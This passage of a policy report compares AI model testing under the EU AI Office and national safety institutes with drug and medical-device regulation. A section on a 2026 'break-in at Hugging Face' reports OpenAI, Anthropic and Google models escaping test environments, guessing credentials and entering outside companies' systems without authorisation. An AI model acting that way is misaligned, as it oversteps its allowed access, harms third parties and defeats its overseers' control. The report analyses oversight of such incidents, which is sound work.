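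The British institute has a similar weakness, though it still publishes. It belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. That closeness helps it get computing power and attention from ministers, but would also make it easier to silence if a future government found its results embarrassing.

### Putting the American centre into law

The Commerce Department created the centre without a dedicated act of Congress, which helps explain why the Trump administration could rename it twice. Members of Congress have proposed giving it a basis in law through a House Science Committee measure in June 2026 and a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

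A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and could oblige it to carry out particular kinds of test. The centre's independence would depend on the details of the law. A director with a fixed term, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, would be more secure than one who can lose the job within days. A duty to publish results by a deadline, with exceptions for dangerous technical details, would make it easier to challenge the centre if it published nothing. The law could also require staff to record any contact with the White House about a test.

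Even if a law made the testing centre permanent, Congress would still have to fund it every year. The EPA has had legal duties and a laboratory for decades, yet its laboratory lost staff in 2025. A permanent centre would also not necessarily be a regulator. It would still need developers' permission to test their models unless the law also required them to hand the models over.

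## A network of national agencies: the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union, but it has no laboratory and relies on staff at national agencies for much of the scientific work. Its American counterpart, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), employs its own reviewers. The two agencies often judge the same drug on much the same evidence, so their records allow a rough comparison between a network and an in-house team.

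### From application to decision

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU runs the clinical trials at its own expense and sends the results to the EMA. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members come mainly from national agencies, appoints two members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur, and each leads a team of assessors.

The two teams assess the application and write their reports separately, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. Other committee members then check whether the reasoning in both reports is sound. Two members of a second committee on drug safety examine the company's plan for managing risks once the drug is on sale. The rapporteurs can recommend inspections of factories or trial sites, which inspectors from the national agencies carry out. The committee combines the results into one report and, by day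 120, sends the company a list of questions.

The clock then stops while the company answers, usually for about three months. The two teams assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee normally sends a second list, which stops the clock for about another month. If serious objections remain, the committee can ask the company to explain itself in person. It can also consult outside experts, including doctors and patients. It must adopt an opinion by day 210. If the members cannot agree, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the dissenters' opinions and names. If the company appeals, a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur re-examine the disputed points using the same data.

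The 210 days exclude the pauses, which averaged 159 days in 2025 according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), so the whole assessment takes about a year. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the European Commission takes the legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*.

European car approval before 2018 also relied on national authorities, but a single lenient authority could approve a polluting car for the whole European market. At the European Medicines Agency, a lenient report on a medicine has to get past a second team, the peer reviewers and the full committee. These checks protect patients against one weak agency, but they protect less against flawed evidence because both teams work from the same application.

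### Who does the work and who pays

The EMA can call on more than 5,000 experts from a network of about 50 national authorities. Its own staff numbered roughly 920 in 2025, not including trainees, temporary workers and experts on loan from national agencies. This estimate is based on the 36 employees who left that year, which the EMA counts as a turnover of 3.9 per cent. The staff organise the assessments, coordinate inspections and run shared databases, including one that collects reports of suspected side effects from across Europe.

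The EMA has fewer experts to draw on for any given drug than the figure of 5,000 suggests. Member states make these experts available, but any one of them may be busy with national work or lack the skills the drug requires.

Companies pay for most of the system through fees. The EMA had a budget of €600 million in 2025. Evaluating medicines and related services brought in 91.4 per cent of its income, and 8.3 per cent came from the EU budget. The agency passes part of the fees on to the national agencies that supply the rapporteurs and their teams.

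The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets new rules on these payments, took full effect in January 2025. The EMA's budget rose by 22 per cent that year, mostly to fund higher payments to national agencies. The text published by the Council of the EU bases the payments on the cost of the work and describes the national agencies' contribution as "fundamental". An earlier European Union draft proposed one rate for each type of fee, whichever country's agency did the work. A single rate is simple, but it may not cover the costs of an agency in an expensive country.

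The network therefore depends on the industry's money, as a private auditor does. But the committee chooses the rapporteurs, so a drug company cannot reward a lenient national agency by hiring it again.

### The medicines laboratories

The rapporteurs judge evidence that the company has produced. A second European network, the Official Medicines Control Laboratories, physically tests medicines. It consists of public laboratories in 34 European countries and seven countries outside Europe, according to the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare (EDQM), which coordinates it. The EDQM belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, although the EU pays part of the cost.

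The laboratories test samples from the market, suspected fakes, and medicines that may have caused harm. Since 1994 they have also tested vaccine batches before release, as Susanne Keitel, then head of the directorate, explained in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*. They do the same for medicines made from human blood.

Members of the network accept each other's results because they work to common standards, so one laboratory can test a batch for several countries. EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines* describes joint audits and training visits that bring the laboratories' quality systems into line. There is also an agreed list of tests for each type of product. In March 2022, for example, the EDQM announced an updated list for one kind of COVID-19 vaccine. Laboratories can also specialise. In a presentation, the EDQM (2025) called work sharing, mutual recognition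 and specialised centres critical to the network's success.

In batch testing, the laboratory compares a sample with an existing specification, much as the vehicle laboratory at Ann Arbor compares exhaust with a limit in grams. This is a narrower job than deciding whether a drug works, and it does not involve repeating the clinical trials.

### Re-analysing the trials

A company's report on a trial normally gives averages and totals. These summarize patient-level data, also called raw data, which record what happened to each participant. A reviewer with these data can rerun the company's analysis, try other methods and see whether a good result depends on a small group of patients.

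The FDA has long asked for patient-level data. In Europe, companies mainly sent text and summary results based on their own statistical analysis, according to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* (2012). Staffing partly explained the difference. Koenig, Slattery and colleagues reported in *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (2014) that the FDA had a large statistics department that routinely re-analysed the most important trials, while European regulators had rather few statisticians.

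Close review can change which claims a regulator approves for a drug. The FDA approved more cautious claims about the benefits of the flu drug Relenza than European regulators did. Mulinari and Davis (2017) compared the two reviews in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice* to find out why. The manufacturer wanted to pool its efficacy data, which can let a strong result in one trial hide a weak one in another. FDA reviewers refused and were also wary of claims about subgroups of patients, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Mulinari and Davis concluded that the FDA's reviewers had understood the evidence better. But this is one drug, and researchers chose it because the regulators were known to disagree.

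The EMA has since tried working with raw data itself. In September 2022 it began a pilot in which companies volunteered patient-level data with their applications. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83 per cent saw some added value in having the data at the start. They thought assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and that the data were most useful for complicated applications or drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. The survey recorded only opinions about a handful of voluntary cases, so it is not evidence that raw data led to better decisions.

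The pilot also showed that expertise varied between national agencies and that the network needed more people who could program statistical analyses or model how a drug moves through the body. Agencies preferred different software and disagreed about whether to store the data centrally.

The EMA planned to compare analyses by the rapporteurs' teams, its own staff and a contractor, but only the teams and the contractor had completed theirs by the end of 2023. The contractor was itself a public body, the Danish Medicines Agency, according to the EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024). The work succeeded, but the EMA warned that a contractor could be less flexible if its contract fixed the deadlines and tasks in advance. Reviewers need that flexibility to follow up anything odd they find partway through.

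The EMA's committee could already demand raw clinical trial data without a new law, as Rueckbeil (2024) noted in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*, but companies did not send them by default. The EMA is aiming for routine submission from 2028, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. The transition to the EU's new medicines law should also end in 2028, according to the timetable in the EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

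### How often the EMA and the FDA agree

The EMA and the FDA rarely reach different decisions on new drugs, which suggests that in-house re-analysis does not make a large difference. Kashoki and colleagues, officials from both agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA initially declined one that the FDA approved. After resubmissions and appeals, they disagreed about only two drugs, both of which the EMA had approved.

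The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because drug regulators approve most of the applications they decide. In 2025 the EMA's committee recommended 104 new medicines and rejected 7, an approval rate *p* of about 94 per cent. Two agencies that each approved drugs at random at that rate would still agree in

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ≈ 88 per cent

of cases. The rate in 2014–16 may have been different, and companies sometimes withdraw weak applications before a decision. Even so, the 92 per cent agreement on first decisions is only slightly better than chance would produce. Resubmissions raised the figure to 98 per cent, but they also raised the share of approvals, and with it the agreement to expect by chance.

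According to the EMA, it and the FDA disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data. Companies more often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes saw extra trials or longer follow-up. Differences in procedure also contributed. Most of the drugs that the FDA approved at the second attempt were approved on additional data that the EMA had already received during its first review, in some cases after pausing the review to ask for them.

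The EMA is sometimes stricter than the FDA. The FDA approved a sickle cell drug, Endari, because patients in a trial had fewer hospital visits, but the EMA's committee decided that the main study had not shown this benefit. *Study: FDA more likely to approve drugs for broader populations than EMA, Swissmedic* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a comparison of 263 drugs approved between 2012 and 2023. The FDA was more likely than the EMA to approve a drug for a wider group of patients than the trials had studied.

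The agencies can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) examined 28 European approvals of cancer drugs that had already received expedited approval from the FDA. In 19 of them, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one point of analysis.

None of these comparisons shows which agency was right, because that would require evidence of what happened to patients afterwards. The two agencies have also cooperated more closely since 2003, and experts from both meet in groups on subjects such as cancer and statistics. The EMA says that each agency evaluates applications independently but that these groups may have helped to align their decisions. Europe's network may therefore benefit from the FDA's in-house work, in which case it would perform less well alone than its record suggests.

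### Britain's departure

Brexit forced the EMA to move its headquarters from London to Amsterdam in 2019. It then reorganised, partly to cope with a "permanently reduced headcount", according to Pink Sheet's *European Medicines Agency Restructures To Tackle New Challenges*. It is still responsible for the lease on its London offices. In 2025 it spent €9.1 million on them and collected €8.8 million from a subtenant. Its management board called the situation unsustainable.

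The agency nevertheless kept working without British assessors. By the end of 2025 it had filled 99.6 per cent of its main category of posts. A network can keep working after losing a large member because the remaining national agencies already know the procedure and can take over as rapporteurs. The number of medicines the agency assesses does not indicate whether the quality of its reviews suffered.

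Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), still used the network's work. The MHRA's *Applications for Community Marketing Authorisations pending on 1 January 2021* set out what companies should do if their application to the EMA was still pending. If the EMA's committee had given a positive opinion, the company could ask the MHRA for a decision in line with it, or apply through a "Reliance Route". Britain could save effort by using European assessments, but it no longer had a vote on them.

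### What AI testing would need

The medicines network works because Europe has many competent national agencies, methods they all accept, a legal right to the companies' data, and a steady income from fees. AI testing does not fully meet any of these conditions, though EU law now comes close to providing the legal right of access.

The shortage of capable agencies is the most serious obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute is outside the EU, and the American centre is small and unstable. When government institutes tested AI agents together in 2025, they divided the work, which is useful but does not provide two teams that can each assess a model and challenge the other's conclusions.

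Laboratories that test AI will take longer to agree on common methods than to adopt common software. Any laboratory can use Inspect, the British institute's testing program, but two laboratories could run the same test on the same model and get different results because one allowed the model far more tokens. They would have to agree on the token limit, the model's tools and whether to switch off its safeguards, then revise the agreement as models improved. A vaccine laboratory can use the same list of tests for much longer.

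The European Commission can now evaluate frontier models without the developer's consent, but the raw data pilot suggests that this power may not be enough. European drug regulators were able to demand patient-level data for years before they had enough staff to use it routinely. An AI regulator could likewise gain access to a model's internal workings but have nobody free to examine them.

Fees could give AI testers a steadier income than annual government budgets. But the EMA collects fees from many drug companies, while only a few developers train frontier models. Each developer would pay a large share of the network's costs, so the law would have to fix the fees and keep developers from choosing their testers.

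Security would also limit how far a regulator could spread the work. National agencies can share a drug application without giving anyone a dangerous tool, but every laboratory that held a copy of a frontier model would be another place someone could steal it from. Controlled access to the model on the developer's servers would reduce that risk, but the network would then depend on those servers to run its tests.

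A network organised by subject might be easier to build than one with a full AI laboratory in every country. Cybersecurity agencies already understand attacks on computer networks, and Britain's agency reviewed the design of Zero Energy. Public health laboratories could also contribute to tests of biological risk. The central regulator would still need people who could turn that expertise into a test and get a model to perform at its best.

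## The EU AI Office: a small staff, contractors and a scientific panel

The European Commission can demand access to frontier models, a power the British and American testing institutes lack. It uses this power through its AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 people. The office therefore buys much of its technical work from contractors. It also consults a panel of 60 scientists. It is still working out how to grade the outside evaluators that developers hire.

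### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability (Article 93). A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

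The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, roughly one that could cause large-scale harm across the Union, without first asking for documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

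The Commission "may decide to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its ...". The article does not require it to use outsiders or to keep its own testers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. Testers can receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the source code, the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces) and the servers that host the model. The developer must not hamper the evaluation with technical limits. The Commission can also order the developer to stop logging what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what a secret test contains.

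In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The American regulators put similar pressure on Volkswagen when they refused to certify its 2016 diesels. But Volkswagen needed a certificate for every new car model. An AI developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission has to spot the problem and act in time.

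### What the contractors do

In 2025 the Commission planned a tender for €9.08 million of technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

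The sixth lot pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents.

According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors on the five risk lots first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios of how harm might occur and thresholds for judging it. They then build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also brief the office on new models and incidents, and carry out complex studies on request. One example is an uplift study, which measures how much AI helps people with a task, as RAND's hacking trial did.

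The new tests will be "private to the Commission". Secrecy is useful because a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. But outside researchers cannot check a secret test for mistakes, so the AI Office's own staff have to find them.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. The work will last three years and include assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave.

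SecureBio is responsible for the biological part of the work. SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt tests it has already written, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and design new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also compare models' results with those of human experts to help the Commission interpret the scores. The Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, is working on sociotechnical risks.

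The budget is small for the work the contracts cover. If every lot lasts three years, as FAR.AI's does, the contracts cost about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of the British institute's £66 million. The comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff, but it gives an idea of how many tests the contractors can build. An average lot has about €1.5 million for all its work, while the British institute spent five months on the Zero Energy network alone.

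### Who else the contractors work for

Developers want the same experts as the Commission. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published in August 2025, includes results from biological tests that SecureBio ran on the model. SecureBio also held an earlier contract with the American government's testing centre. Neither SecureBio nor FAR.AI mentioned work for developers when announcing the EU contract, and the Commission's summary of the tender contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

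The hope of repeat business could lead a contractor to favour a developer, though nothing described here is evidence that one has. The contractor here also helps to set the thresholds for judging risk and will know what is in the Commission's secret tests. If it also advises a developer, the Commission needs some assurance that the team doing that work and the team working for the Commission do not share what they know.

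The rules are stricter for experts whom the European Commission appoints to carry out a formal evaluation under Article 92, who must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission has to consider whether an expert and a provider share ownership, management, staff or resources, and whether they have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

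The regulation does not automatically disqualify an evaluator over a recent contract, however, so much depends on how the Commission applies it. An evaluator that tested a model for OpenAI in the spring might be allowed to build the Commission's private test but not to run it on OpenAI's next model. A strict reading would protect the independence of the results but could exclude some of the few people who know how to do the testing.

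### The scientific panel

The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to a scientific panel, which warns the AI Office about systemic risks and advises it on how to evaluate models. Most work at universities, and they serve renewable two-year terms. No more than three can come from any one country. A member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during the term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This rule is clearer than the one for appointed evaluators. Members also publicly declare their interests.

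The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a simple majority of members must approve. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model, asking for corrective measures or designating the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. A third of the members, or 20 if every seat is full, can authorise a request for information.

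The scientific panel can base an alert on published research or a known incident, so it does not need a laboratory to raise one. But its members have other jobs and cannot replace full-time testers. The Commission may appoint them without an open call to evaluate a model, which saves time, but a scientist who voted for an alert could then judge whether it was right.

The panel also overlaps with the contractors. One member, Adam Gleave, co-founded the contractor FAR.AI, so he could vote on an alert that leads to more work for it. This does not tie him to a developer, and some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. The Commission could still ask members to abstain from votes that affect their own organisations.

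### Grading the developers' evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, and the code of practice describes when they should use outside evaluators. Developers normally choose these evaluators themselves, so the AI Office plans to score the evaluators on competence and independence. It has told them how parts of the scoring system might work.

On 15 July 2026 the office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations with experience of testing general-purpose models. They suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. In October the office published its response in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under these requirements, an evaluator should know the risk in question and have the skills to test for it, and the developer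 should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator. The office may change its views as the field develops.

The public body would assess the auditors, as with radio-frequency devices in the United States. This needs far fewer public testers than running every evaluation, but the scores will depend on the quality of the evidence behind them. The AI Office can check a contract for financial ties, but someone has to repeat some of an evaluator's tests to know whether they draw out a model's full abilities. The organisations that commented on the proposal may also be among those graded under it. They know the subject best, but they have an interest in criteria they can meet.

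The office has scheduled another workshop, on embedded evaluations, for January 2027. In these evaluations, outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay, and what they should be allowed to see. It also asks when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies or wait before taking a job at one. The office has invited proposals, particularly from organisations that have done this work or soon will.

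### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Commission faced its first test before its enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Stan reported that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

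Other developers had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that, during a security test, a Gemini model had found information online, guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise, and entered the systems of three real companies (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered security, including whether models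 run in environments they cannot escape, external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use models. The panel met that day to discuss loss of control and whether humans can still follow what the newest models are doing.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

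Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But the version adopted in 2024 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' internal tests outside the Commission's authority.

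The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could reply that a model that breaks into a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But "testing in real-world conditions" describes a planned trial better than an accident. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model already on sale, which may matter in the case of Sol. And the developers' duties under the Act had applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

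Under a broad reading of the exemption, the Commission would have to wait for a model's release, and could then examine the finished product but not the conditions in which the company tested it. This gap would be serious because developers often switch off a model's safeguards during internal tests, which can make an escape at that stage especially dangerous.

More than four months after the break-in, every step that the Commission had announced or journalists had reported was a written request for information, not an evaluation under Article 92. Documents are a sensible place to start, because an investigator needs the logs to see what the models did. But when Volkswagen offered explanations for its emissions, California's engineers could check each one by testing a car on rollers. To check a developer's account of an escape, the AI Office would have to run the model in the original test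 environment and see whether it got out again. Its powers seem wide enough for that, since they extend to the developer's servers, but it would also need people who could run the test without causing a second break-in.

### The argument about staffing

Critics doubt that the AI Office has those people. In November, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

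Before the powers took effect, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Virkkunen replied that the safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office, and pointed to their background, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered it access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen added that requests for information and model access would become mandatory in August.

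Her answer shows that the office has some technical competence, but it is weaker evidence of its capacity. The same unit has to supervise six sets of contracts, grade evaluators, read developers' safety reports and investigate incidents at several companies. The British institute has a much larger technical staff and almost none of those regulatory duties, and it still needed a security firm's help with Zero Energy. A unit of 40 could probably run a few tests of its own each year and check some of its contractors' work, but it could not test every frontier model for all five kinds of risk.

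More staff would not solve every problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still set many of the definitions the office has to apply. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of such choices and make every developer explain its own. That would make results easier to compare, and a small team could do it without running any tests.

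As a more direct remedy, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers. These teams could see tests as they happen, but they would need staff, and the office is already short of people.

### Public networks for AI testing

Governments have begun to try an alternative, which is to borrow staff from other public bodies. France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025 without setting up a new agency. It brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms. A network built this way starts with skilled staff and working laboratories, but its members also have other duties, which limit the time they can spend on AI.

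Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's members have run joint tests, including the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Joint tests help institutes find out why they get different results from the same model, and let smaller institutes, such as Kenya's, contribute languages and local knowledge that larger ones lack.

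The network works very differently from the European Medicines Agency. The EMA's national teams are paid fees and work to deadlines to produce a single opinion on which the Commission can act. The AI institutes choose what to test together, but they do not jointly decide whether a model is safe. Most depend on developers for early access to models. The AI Office can legally demand that access, but it cannot simply pass it on to a foreign institute, because anyone who evaluates a model for the Commission must meet the Commission's rules on independence and confidentiality.

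Within the EU, the AI Office might come closer to the EMA's model. A public laboratory such as LNE would probably satisfy the independence rules more easily than a private evaluator with clients in the industry, but few member states could offer one. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in the industry. 高 noted that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for the AI Act, although the deadline was in August 2025.

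In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and asked for common standards and possibly a new international body to verify compliance. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, but the United States, Britain, France and Japan did not (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). All seven helped to found the network of institutes. That leaves the signatories without the United States, where most leading developers are based, and Britain, which has the best-equipped public testing institute. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency.

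## Testing delegated to private bodies and manufacturers: medical devices and aircraft

The EU's AI Office plans to grade evaluators whom AI developers choose and pay. Two older systems delegate even more. In the European Union, private companies chosen and paid by the manufacturer decide whether a hip implant may go on sale. In the United States, Boeing's own employees approve parts of its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both systems handle far more work than public staff could alone. In each, a disaster later exposed a problem that the public authority had been poorly placed to see.

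### How a notified body works

An organisation that wants to certify medical devices in the EU applies to the country where it is based. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, that country must have an authority that assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The designated organisations are called notified bodies, and many are commercial companies.

A manufacturer can contract with any notified body in the EU that covers its type of product, and it pays that body's fees. Simple products such as ordinary bandages do not need a notified body. For riskier ones, the notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making and inspecting the product, and handling complaints. For the riskiest class, which includes breast implants, it also examines the design, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies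 Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state.

National authorities do not usually approve devices themselves, but they can inspect factories and stop sales if they suspect a danger. In the United States, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may market a device (Cohen 2012, *Notified bodies*).

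### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland was responsible for assessing PIP's quality system and design dossier (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*). The approved specification called for medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled implants with much cheaper industrial silicone.

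TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and found that it was following the rules. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence beforehand. The auditors did not test the implants or go through the company's business records. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had to inspect only the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

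Doctors noticed the problem first, because the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 French inspectors went to the factory after reports about the implants increased and PIP gave inconsistent answers. They found the industrial silicone, and the French authorities suspended sales, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). Jeanneaud (2013), in *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*, reported that about 300,000 women were affected. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) put the number at more than 400,000 women in 68 countries.

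Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 (Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017)). She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but that it did have to act if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law.

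German courts dismissed every claim against TÜV Rheinland, in more than 240 decisions, according to the company's *PIP breast implants*. French courts disagreed with one another. In 2013 a court in Toulon ruled that the company had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance". An appeal court cleared it in 2015, but in 2018 France's highest court overturned that ruling and sent the case to a different court, as Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported. In January 2021 the Versailles Court of Appeal found no breach of duty in similar proceedings. Later that year the Paris Court of Appeal ruled against the company, which cited the Versailles judgment in its response, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. In the criminal cases, the courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud.

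The European court's ruling suggests that TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud because the law did not require the checks most likely to expose it, and not necessarily because the manufacturer was paying the firm. A public inspector with the same limited duties, who announced each visit and never tested an implant, might have missed it too. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it read a developer's safety procedures but never ran the model, or if it tested a model thoroughly and the developer then released a different version.

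### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph investigated how notified bodies compete for customers. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company and invented a metal hip implant, the Changi, modelled on one that had come off the market in 2010 for safety reasons. They asked 14 of the EU system's 78 notified bodies, in five countries, for certification quotes, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The implant's dossier disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices More*.

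Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave provisional approval to the undercover reporters' hip implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. That body's fee depended partly on whether the product passed. Two notified bodies in Turkey offered to loosen their requirements to speed up approval. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, recounts that the reporters also visited an office block in Seoul in their search for a European licence.

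The investigation ended before the hip reached certification, so it cannot show how many of these bodies would have let it onto the market. One company, SGS, said its technical review would have found the problem and the hip would not have received a CE mark (Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*). The Hungarian regulator investigated its own notified bodies and found that none had certified the hip, signed a contract or even made an offer (the Hungarian Government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*).

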